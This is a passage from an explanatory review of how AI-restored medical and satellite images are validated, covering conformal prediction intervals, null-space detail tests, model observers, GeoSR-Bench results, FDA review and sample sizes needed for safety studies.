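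An interval for the result of a task is closer to what a doctor needs. In *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2025), the same team trained a program on full knee scans to give a probability for each of five abnormalities, including meniscus tears. They then used a scan taken eight times faster to calculate five intervals, each meant to contain one of the probabilities the program would have given for the full scan.

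Five separate 90% intervals would all be correct only 59% of the time if their errors were independent. The researchers therefore put the five errors on a common scale, took the largest in each calibration case, and used those largest errors to calibrate all five intervals together. With a 90% target, all five intervals were correct for 90.0% of test slices. A poor generative model makes these intervals wider but doesn't invalidate them.

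The guarantee covers what the program would output on the full scan, which may be wrong about the patient's disease. If the program would have missed a tear on the full scan, a correct interval contains that wrong answer. The test also split the data by slice rather than by patient, so many test slices probably came from the same knees as calibration slices, and coverage for new patients could be lower.

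The paper also addresses scans that stop once an interval is narrow enough. Guaranteeing the interval at each stage separately doesn't guarantee it at the stage where the scan stops. In the team's earlier DISTS experiment, coverage at that point was 93.2% instead of the intended 95%. Calibrating all the stages together restored the guarantee but made the scans somewhat longer.

### When new images differ from the calibration set

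All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the new case could swap places with any calibration case without changing the probabilities. A different scanner, a new protocol or a different mix of patients breaks this assumption. The interval may then contain the true value more or less often than the stated rate, and the calculation doesn't show which.

For example, suppose 5% of the patients in a calibration set have a lesion, and the intervals are wrong for all of them but correct for everyone else. Coverage is then 95%, so the intervals meet a 90% guarantee even though they are wrong for every patient with a lesion. If a cancer centre where half the patients have lesions uses the same intervals, coverage falls to 50%.

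Wen and colleagues tested a mild shift by calibrating on the central slice of each knee and testing on slices nearer the edge, with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage for PSNR fell below the target only beyond the seventh slice from the centre. Coverage for LPIPS declined slightly, while for SSIM and DISTS it stayed above 90%. All the slices came from one collection of knee scans, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a new scanner or a rare disease. The team recommends recalibrating for a different body part and, where possible, for each scanner manufacturer and field strength.

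Recalibration normally needs new reference images. *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems* (2025) avoids this by estimating the error from the noisy measurements. In denoising and deblurring, its uncertainty intervals were about as accurate as those calibrated with references.

### Searching for other scenes that fit

Iagaru and colleagues propose two procedures that test whether the measurement could have come from a different scene. The first applies the forward model to each image in a collection of real images, keeps those whose simulated measurements match the recorded data to within the noise, and picks the two that differ most in the area of interest. Half the difference between these two images is the smallest worst-case error that any model could achieve. A person then inspects both images to see whether the difference matters.

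The search needs no restoration model, but it is inconclusive if it finds no match. It found none among fastMRI's more than 16,500 brain slices. The U-Net's reconstructions showed the details that distinguished the two scans in each of the closest pairs, so their eightfold-accelerated measurements must have differed by more than noise.

For Sentinel-2, the researchers had only 179 pairs of images, so they cut them into more than 160,000 patches, each 40 m across, with 16 × 16 fine pixels and 4 × 4 coarse ones. Many patches now had matches. They found that the error of the diffusion model by Donike and colleagues was often close to the theoretical minimum, which suggests that the model tended to return something between the possible scenes instead of producing sharp detail.

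Because the search treats each patch separately, it can produce alternatives that make little sense in context. In one scene, an alternative showed farmland in the middle of a forest, which was consistent with the coarse pixels but unlikely given the surroundings.

### Pasting a detail into the restored image

The second procedure starts from a specific question, such as whether the model could have missed a cyst at a particular spot:

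1. Check that the restored image is realistic and consistent with the measurement.
2. Take the detail from another image and place it at the chosen spot.
3. Remove the part of this change that the instrument would have recorded, which leaves only the null-space part.
4. Add what remains to the restored image and blend the edges.
5. Judge whether the result looks realistic and still shows the detail.

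For a single-coil MRI scan, the third step takes the Fourier transform of the change d, sets the measured lines to zero and transforms back:

d_null = F⁻¹((1 − M) ⊙ F(d))

where M is 1 on the measured lines and 0 elsewhere. If the edited image is realistic and clearly shows the detail, the measurement can't rule it out. If the detail has faded or become distorted, the real one would have left a trace in the data, and the user can trust the restoration on that point. The same steps can test whether a detail in the restored image might be false, by pasting plain background over it.

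Iagaru and colleagues used this procedure in the eightfold MRI test in which the U-Net failed to show added vessels and a pineal cyst. They reconstructed the scan with the cyst from 11 versions of the data, ten of them with added noise. In the area of the cyst, the outputs were about 90 times closer to one another than to the edited scan. Someone judging reliability by the spread of these outputs would not have been warned that the cyst was missing.

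The tumour-like mass in the same test left a clear trace in the measurement, so its null-space part looked quite different from the original. It was less clear whether this distorted version could pass for real anatomy. If it could, the U-Net's reconstruction would have left out an important abnormality, because it did not show the distorted version either.

In the Sentinel-2 trial, the researchers replaced buildings in good condition with ones in poor condition. Almost all of this change was in the null space, and the edited image looked realistic. The coarse image therefore couldn't show the buildings' condition, which supports the concern about using super-resolution to assess damage. When the researchers tried to remove a group of houses, the third step left the houses blurred but still present. The houses' overall brightness had affected the 10 m pixels, so any consistent model should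 show something similar there.

The diffusion model mostly restored the original details even when given the coarse version of an edited image. In one example, however, only seven of 11 runs were close enough to the original to meet the researchers' definition of a transferred detail. Repeated sampling would have given some warning in that case.

The procedure works only when the forward model is known and linear. The Sentinel-2 trial used a standard formula for shrinking images, and the real sensor may record slightly more or less than the formula predicts. Blending also changes the simulated data slightly, usually by an amount comparable to noise. A realistic result shows that a detail is possible but not how likely it is. A radiologist would also have to think of the cyst before testing for it.

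## Testing by the task the image serves, and what regulators ask for

A doctor needs to know whether an image still shows a tumour. Task-based assessment tests this directly, whereas an uncertainty interval or a hallucination score only describes the image. Delfino and colleagues contrast task-based assessment with two easier measures of image quality, readers' overall ratings and computed scores such as SSIM. Neither shows how useful an image is for answering a particular diagnostic question.

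A task-based test has five steps:

1. State the task, for example finding liver metastases up to 10 mm wide.
2. Collect cases with a known answer. In a phantom (a manufactured test object), the design gives the answer. For patients, it comes from another type of scan or a panel of experts.
3. Restore the images with the new method and with an established one.
4. Have readers, or a program that stands in for them, decide whether each image shows the target.
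5. Compare the rates of missed and false findings.

The test cases must include some without the target, or the test can't measure false findings. The result applies only to the conditions of the test. Delfino and colleagues note that scanner settings, software versions and the information readers receive may affect the result, and that success on one task is often weak evidence of success on another.

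In a two-alternative forced-choice test, readers see two images, only one of which contains a lesion, and pick the one they think contains it. Guessing gives 50% correct. Readers can instead rate their confidence that each image contains a lesion. The ROC curve then plots, for every confidence cutoff, the share of images with lesions that they flag against the share of lesion-free images that they wrongly flag. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the share of correct answers expected in the forced-choice test.

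In a multi-reader study, several people read the same cases with both methods, usually weeks apart so that they don't remember the cases. Comparing each reader's results between methods removes differences in skill, and the spread between readers shows how much the outcome depends on who is reading. In the study of AI-reconstructed liver scans, readers preferred those scans but found fewer metastases on them, so ratings can't replace such a test.

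### Detectability and model observers

Reader studies take time, and nobody can scan a patient repeatedly just to compare settings. Physicists therefore often use phantoms and replace the reader with a formula called a model observer (Anam, Naufal and colleagues, 2025, *Automated measurement of detectability index in CT imaging*).

One of the simplest is the non-prewhitening observer, which Poludniowski, Titternes and Thor (2025), in *A practical approach to the spatial‐domain calculation of nonprewhitening model observers*, apply to CT. It multiplies each pixel i_j by a template value w_j and adds up the products:

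L = Σ w_j · i_j

The template is the average difference between images with and without the lesion, so L is large when an image resembles the lesion. ("Non-prewhitening" means that the formula does not correct for noise that is correlated between neighbouring pixels.) The detectability d′ is the gap between the average values of L with and without the lesion, divided by the spread:

d′ = (L₁ − L₀) / √(½σ₁² + ½σ₀²)

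L₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation of L with the lesion, and L₀ and σ₀ are those without it. If L is normally distributed, the AUC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For a uniform lesion with contrast c that covers N pixels, in independent noise with standard deviation σ, d′ equals c√N/σ. A 10 HU lesion in 20 HU noise has a d′ of 1.5 if it covers nine pixels, which gives an AUC of 0.86. If it covers 100 pixels, d′ is 5 and the AUC is above 0.999. A denoiser that halves both the noise and the lesion's contrast leaves d′ unchanged, although the image looks much cleaner.

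People usually do worse than this formula predicts. Researchers may therefore add a filter that imitates the eye's sensitivity to different spatial frequencies, and internal noise to represent the reader's inconsistency. Poludniowski and colleagues set the internal noise equal to the noise in L, which divides d′ by √2 and lowers the AUC for the nine-pixel lesion to 0.77.

A sharper image can have a lower d′. Anam and colleagues calculated d′, the detectability index, for a simulated 5 mm lesion with four CT reconstruction filters. The sharpest filter gave the lowest d′ because it also let through the most noise. They tested only conventional reconstruction.

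*Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (2021) points out that denoising can't improve the performance of an ideal observer, which already uses all the information in the image. Denoising may still help people or simpler model observers, which don't use all of that information. A better result in a reader study therefore doesn't mean the network recovered information the scanner missed.

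### When the formula or the phantom misleads

The link between d′ and AUC assumes that L follows a bell curve, and a neural network can break that assumption. Suppose a network shows a lesion at full contrast in half of the noisy scans, erases it in the other half and never invents one. The formulas give a d′ of 1.41 and an AUC of 0.84. The true AUC is 0.75, because the reader recognizes the lesion half the time and has to guess the other half. A linear observer can also overlook changes in shape or texture that a radiologist would notice, because it bases its decision on a single weighted sum.

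A common shortcut can also make a network look better than it is. Physicists often calculate d′ from separate measurements of the scanner's sharpness and noise spectrum instead of scanning test lesions many times. This assumes the noise has the same statistical properties throughout the region and doesn't change when a lesion is present.

Poludniowski and colleagues compared the shortcut with direct measurements on a phantom containing iodine-filled cavities 1 to 10 mm wide, scanned 26 to 110 times per setting. The two methods agreed closely for conventional reconstruction. The shortcut gave higher detectability than the direct measurements for a commercial deep-learning product and strong iterative reconstruction. The discrepancy was no more than 10% of the range of d′ values, but it was larger with the eye filter.

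The phantom's plain background remains a problem even with direct measurement. A method that favours flat regions may do better on a phantom than in a patient, while a network trained only on patient images may do worse on a phantom because its training data included nothing like it.

Developers can use a test of this kind, called LCD-CT, from the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*. It uses a uniform cylinder with four faint discs:

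| Disc diameter | Contrast |
|---|---|
| 3 mm | 14 HU |
| 5 mm | 7 HU |
| 7 mm | 5 HU |
| 10 mm | 3 HU |

In independent noise, d′ is proportional to diameter times contrast, so the discs are about equally hard to detect. The test uses a channelized Hotelling observer, which first reduces each image to a few bands of spatial frequency, much as human vision does, and then weights the bands to allow for correlated noise. About 200 pairs of images, one with a disc and one without, are enough. A developer can use it to compare AI and conventional reconstruction at the same dose, or to find how far the dose can fall before AI images lose their advantage over full-dose conventional ones.

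According to the catalogue, a dose reduction established this way does not transfer directly to clinical tasks on particular patients. The observer also knows where each disc is, so a false lesion anywhere else in the image doesn't affect the result.

In August 2025, the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) and Xin He, an FDA scientist, formally asked the agency to remove the tool. PEER's *Information Quality Act Demand for Correction* (2025) calls the channelized Hotelling observer unfalsifiable and unreliable. In May 2026, FDA (2026) refused, replying that only hypotheses have to be falsifiable, not the tools for testing them, and that scientists have used such observers for more than two decades. It added that LCD-CT results alone cannot support claims about particular patients or diseases. PEER has since appealed in its *Information Quality Act Request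 for Reconsideration* (2026).

The FDA's distinction is reasonable, but the idea that a model observer predicts what radiologists find in AI-processed CT is a hypothesis that can be tested. The catalogue's comparison with human readers comes from a breast X-ray imaging trial, so it doesn't settle the question for CT.

Body size matters too. In a poster on testing CT denoisers for children, the FDA cautions that a network designed for adults may not work as well in children, and it proposes testing with child-sized phantoms.

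### Satellite images as input for maps

The satellite equivalent of a reader study is to make a map from the restored image and compare it with a trusted map. GeoSR-Bench, the benchmark in *Beyond Visual Fidelity*, does this. It covers about 36,000 locations, of which about 16,000 have labels for a mapping task. Half of the benchmark tests sharpening from the 500 m resolution of the MODIS sensor to the 30 m of Landsat-8. The other half tests sharpening from the 10 m of Sentinel-2 to the 0.6 m of NAIP aerial photographs. Both tasks increase the resolution by a factor of nearly 17.

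The researchers tested nine super-resolution models with three mapping programs on five tasks in each half, a total of 270 combinations. They retrained the programs on each model's output and also trained them on the coarse images. The Hanoi study of SEN4X did not train mapping programs on either type of image.

The table shows the best result from any of the three programs and, for super-resolved images, from any of the nine models. F1 combines the share of a class that the program finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The three estimates are scored by error, so lower is better, and the units differ between rows.

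| Task | Coarse image | Best super-resolved image | Real fine image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers (F1), from MODIS | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Urban land cover (F1), from MODIS | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Crop types (F1), from MODIS | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Plant growth (error), from MODIS | 3.12 | 2.13 | 2.82 |
| Tree height (error), from MODIS | 6.41 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Buildings (F1), from Sentinel-2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
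| Roads (F1), from Sentinel-2 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Vermont land cover (F1), from Sentinel-2 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Chesapeake land cover (F1), from Sentinel-2 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Tree height (error), from Sentinel-2 | 1.85 | 1.91 | 1.55 |

The comparison favours super-resolution, because the middle column is the best of 27 results and the first is the best of only three. Even so, of the seven classification tasks, only road mapping improved by more than 0.01. *Beyond Visual Fidelity* reports much larger gains for some individual programs. SegFormer's F1 for buildings, for example, rose from 0.12 on the coarse images to as much as 0.46 with super-resolution. But another program, Swin Transformer, already reached 0.50 on the coarse images, so switching programs improved building mapping about as much as super-resolution did.

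Super-resolution clearly improved the estimates of plant growth and tree height from MODIS, and the tree height estimates were slightly better than those from real Landsat images. The researchers suggest that the super-resolved images contained less noise. Both tasks depend more on a good value for each area than on an exact outline. The plant growth result is weaker evidence than a comparison with ground measurements would be, because its reference values were themselves estimated from Landsat.

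### How the types of model compared

Four of the nine models were transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to one another. One was a neural operator, which treats an image as a continuous function, so it can produce the image at any resolution. These five were trained to minimize pixel error. The other four were two GANs and two diffusion models.

The transformers and the neural operator had the highest PSNR and gave most of the improvements on the MODIS tasks. On the Sentinel-2 tasks, the GAN SeD did best, narrowly ahead of the transformer RGT. With the Swin program, SeD reached an F1 of 0.51 for buildings and 0.69 for roads, and RGT reached 0.50 and 0.68. ESRGAN, the other GAN, scored only 0.39 and 0.57, so a model's type alone doesn't reliably predict how useful it is.

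The diffusion models generally did worse than the others, but their results varied widely. On river images, BiDiff had a PSNR of 8.5 dB, while UPSR had 31.1 dB. BiDiff is heavily compressed to save memory, so its results are weak evidence about diffusion models in general. On the California tree-height task, BiDiff generated small trees that looked detailed but were often in the wrong places.

Image scores were an unreliable guide to map quality. *Beyond Visual Fidelity* found that across all nine models, higher PSNR usually went with better maps, especially in the MODIS half. One very poor model can create much of this correlation by scoring badly on both. Among the three or four best models for a task, the correlation was unstable and often negative. On buildings, the neural operator had a higher PSNR than SeD (18.9 against 18.8 dB) but a lower F1 with the Swin program (0.44 against 0.51).

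The researchers also compared the semivariogram, which measures how much pixels a distance h apart differ:

γ(h) = (1/2N) Σ (z_i − z_j)²

where z_i and z_j are the values of two pixels and N is the number of pairs. For an image with the same statistics throughout, this contains essentially the same information about spatial variation as the power spectrum, and likewise omits where structures are. ESRGAN matched the semivariograms of the real fine images best in both halves of the benchmark. Yet in 17 of the 21 combinations of a classification task and a mapping program, its images gave worse maps than the coarse originals. Errors in color also contributed, but realistic spatial statistics clearly did not make the maps accurate. The semivariogram was a better guide on several Sentinel-2 tasks, where its correlation with map quality was positive.

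Another test was to find individual dead trees with crowns 5 to 10 m wide, smaller than a Sentinel-2 pixel. A program found almost none of them in the original images, and super-resolution raised its score by at most 4 percentage points. PSNR was about 18 dB, similar to that on the building images, so it didn't reveal the failure. GeoSR-Bench doesn't yet cover counting objects, detecting change or assessing disaster damage, which are among the uses most vulnerable to false detail.

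### How restoration devices reach the US market

Delfino and colleagues describe how the FDA reviews medical imaging devices, giving their own views rather than agency policy. Most of these devices are in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The manufacturer has to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, meaning that it is as safe and effective for its stated use.

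That stated use, called the indication, is often very general, such as producing images of structures throughout the body. Manufacturers support it with laboratory tests and overall assessments of image quality. FDA guidance for MRI, nuclear medicine, ultrasound and some X-ray devices also asks for sample clinical images to show that the device can produce images of diagnostic quality. For a general indication, manufacturers usually provide no data on specific tasks such as finding small metastases. To claim that the device works for such a task, a manufacturer has to submit supporting evidence.

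Delfino and colleagues give three reasons for this approach. It keeps the evidence requirements consistent for products of the same type. A scanner has so many uses that requiring a clinical study of each would be too burdensome, and US policy is to ask for the least burdensome adequate evidence. Measurements of image quality can sometimes replace clinical tests. After a device reaches the market, manufacturers have to monitor for harm, report it, and recall defective products, and the FDA can require further surveillance.

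These are good reasons not to demand a trial for every use, but an AI restoration network can produce convincing sample images and good overall scores while losing small lesions, as in the eightfold MRI example by the same FDA staff. Monitoring after sale is also better suited to visible faults, because a doctor who never sees a lesion can't report that it is missing. Testing a few difficult, common tasks for each type of scan would help catch these losses without requiring a study of every use. Delfino and colleagues themselves call for validated image measures that could stand in for clinical tasks.

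The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for an advisory committee, notes that generative models may give different outputs for the same input and may produce false content that looks authentic. It proposes considering a device's whole life, from data collection to monitoring after release. These points apply to a diffusion model that reconstructs scans, but most of the paper's examples are about chatbots, diagnosis and paperwork. It is expressly a discussion paper and not guidance, so it sets no test for restored images.

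### sFRC in the FDA catalogue

In September 2025, the FDA added sFRC, the local comparison test by Kc and colleagues, to its tool catalogue. The test is meant for developers of CT and MRI software that works from incomplete or low-resolution data, who can use it during development and include the results in an application to the agency.

The entry lists other limits besides the need for a matching reference image. Developers have tested sFRC for super-resolution and incomplete data, but not for converting one type of scan into another. Users have to set the hallucination threshold themselves, and the right value may differ between body parts and types of scan. The entry does not specify how many flagged patches would make a device unacceptable.

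Listing a tool in the catalogue does not endorse it for a particular use. The FDA explained in its reply about LCD-CT that these tools are voluntary and that it has not formally qualified them as device development tools. A manufacturer therefore has to show that whichever test it chooses suits its device.

### Evidence for commercial MRI products

Published studies could fill part of the gap. Fransen, Roest and colleagues (2025), in *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration*, searched the products of 1,046 companies that exhibited at two large radiology meetings and found 14 designed to shorten MRI scans. Four had no peer-reviewed article on clinical performance, and the other ten had 21 articles in total.

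Only four of the 21 articles tested diagnostic performance on newly collected cases, and none did so in more than 100 patients. Nine articles mentioned the risk of hallucinated artifacts, but none analysed such artifacts. The search ended in June 2024 and included at most three articles per product, so Fransen and colleagues may have missed some evidence. Manufacturers may also have given regulators data that they did not publish. According to the review, Europe has no public database of such data, while the FDA publishes summaries of the basis for its decisions in the United States.

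One of the 21 articles shows that a study collecting only quality ratings can miss a decline in diagnostic agreement. The product generated one type of spine image from other images of the same patient. Readers rated the quality of the generated images half a point higher than that of the real scans on a five-point scale, but their agreement in detecting abnormalities fell by about 3%.

### How many patients a safety study needs

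Hallucinations are probably rare in scans made under recommended settings, so a small study can easily contain none. If an error never occurs in n independent cases, the highest true rate p still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 100 patients, p is 3.0%. At that rate, a hospital that performs 10,000 such scans a year would have about 300 with an error. For 33 patients, the number in Ruff and colleagues' study of brain tumour surgery, p is 8.7%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error. Someone also has to check every case against a reliable reference, because errors may otherwise go unnoticed.

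Testing for lost lesions requires even more patients, because only those who have a lesion can show whether lesions are lost. If one patient in ten has a small lesion, 100 patients provide about ten lesions. Even if all ten are found, the true loss rate could still be 26%. Several lesions in one patient aren't fully independent cases, since the same scanner settings and body size affect them all.

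Comparing two methods also requires a large sample. Suppose AI images hide 3% of the lesions that standard images show, but reveal another 1% that standard images miss. A study that compared both images of every lesion would need about 780 lesions for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Njølstad and colleagues' liver study, one of the more careful, included 348 lesions. In a study of that size, "no significant difference" does not rule out a small but real loss in detection.

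Phantoms and simulated lesions can supply thousands of cases cheaply, but their anatomy is simpler than that of real patients. It makes sense to use them first to find the conditions under which a network fails, and then focus the patient study on those conditions.

### Recommendations for nuclear medicine

The DREAM report by Xia and colleagues recommends combining several kinds of checks for AI-processed nuclear medicine images. If a reference scan exists, developers can compare the processed image with it directly, for example using the hallucination index. Without one, they can measure how far the network's internal features for a new image lie from those of its training images. This can reveal unfamiliar cases, but it can't be used to compare models fairly because each model has its own features.

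For a task-based check, experts or trained programs outline the lesions on both the AI image and the reference. The Dice coefficient then measures their overlap:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where A and B are the outlined regions. A false lesion lowers the score, but possibly not by much. If readers outline the same 100 ml of real tumour on both images and 1 ml of false tumour on the AI image, Dice is still 0.995. Counting false and missing lesions separately would expose the error.

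Xia and colleagues also suggest that physicians rate hallucinations from 1 (severe, unsuitable for clinical use) to 5 (none detectable), draw a box around each one and describe it in a few words. They warn that even experts may be fooled without a reference scan. They want errors in the liver or lungs to count for more than errors in less critical areas such as the bowel. Nuclear medicine does not yet have a shared, labelled collection of hallucinated images, and they call for one to train automatic detectors.

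They also propose that developers publish clear guidelines on where a model should and shouldn't be used. Task-based tests could make these guidelines specific, for example by establishing the lowest tracer dose at which readers still find lesions of a stated size.

### Labels on enhanced images

Labeling an image as AI-enhanced can prompt the user to look for false details. Delfino and colleagues argue that doctors who don't know that AI has enhanced an image are less likely to recognize its limits. For a scan, the most useful label would give the software's name and version, the acceleration or dose reduction, and the tasks on which the manufacturer has tested the software. Keeping a conventional reconstruction of the same data would let a radiologist check a doubtful finding.

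Satellite images need similar information because they often pass from one user to another. The terms for free Sentinel data require anyone who distributes an altered version to state that it contains modified Copernicus Sentinel data, but the wording is the same for a simple color correction and a tenfold enlargement by a generative model. A file's stated pixel size can also mislead, since a super-resolved image may list 1 m pixels even though the satellite measured the ground in 10 m pixels. Giving both pixel sizes, along with the model's name and the dates of the original images, would let a user see which structures are smaller than anything the satellite could resolve.
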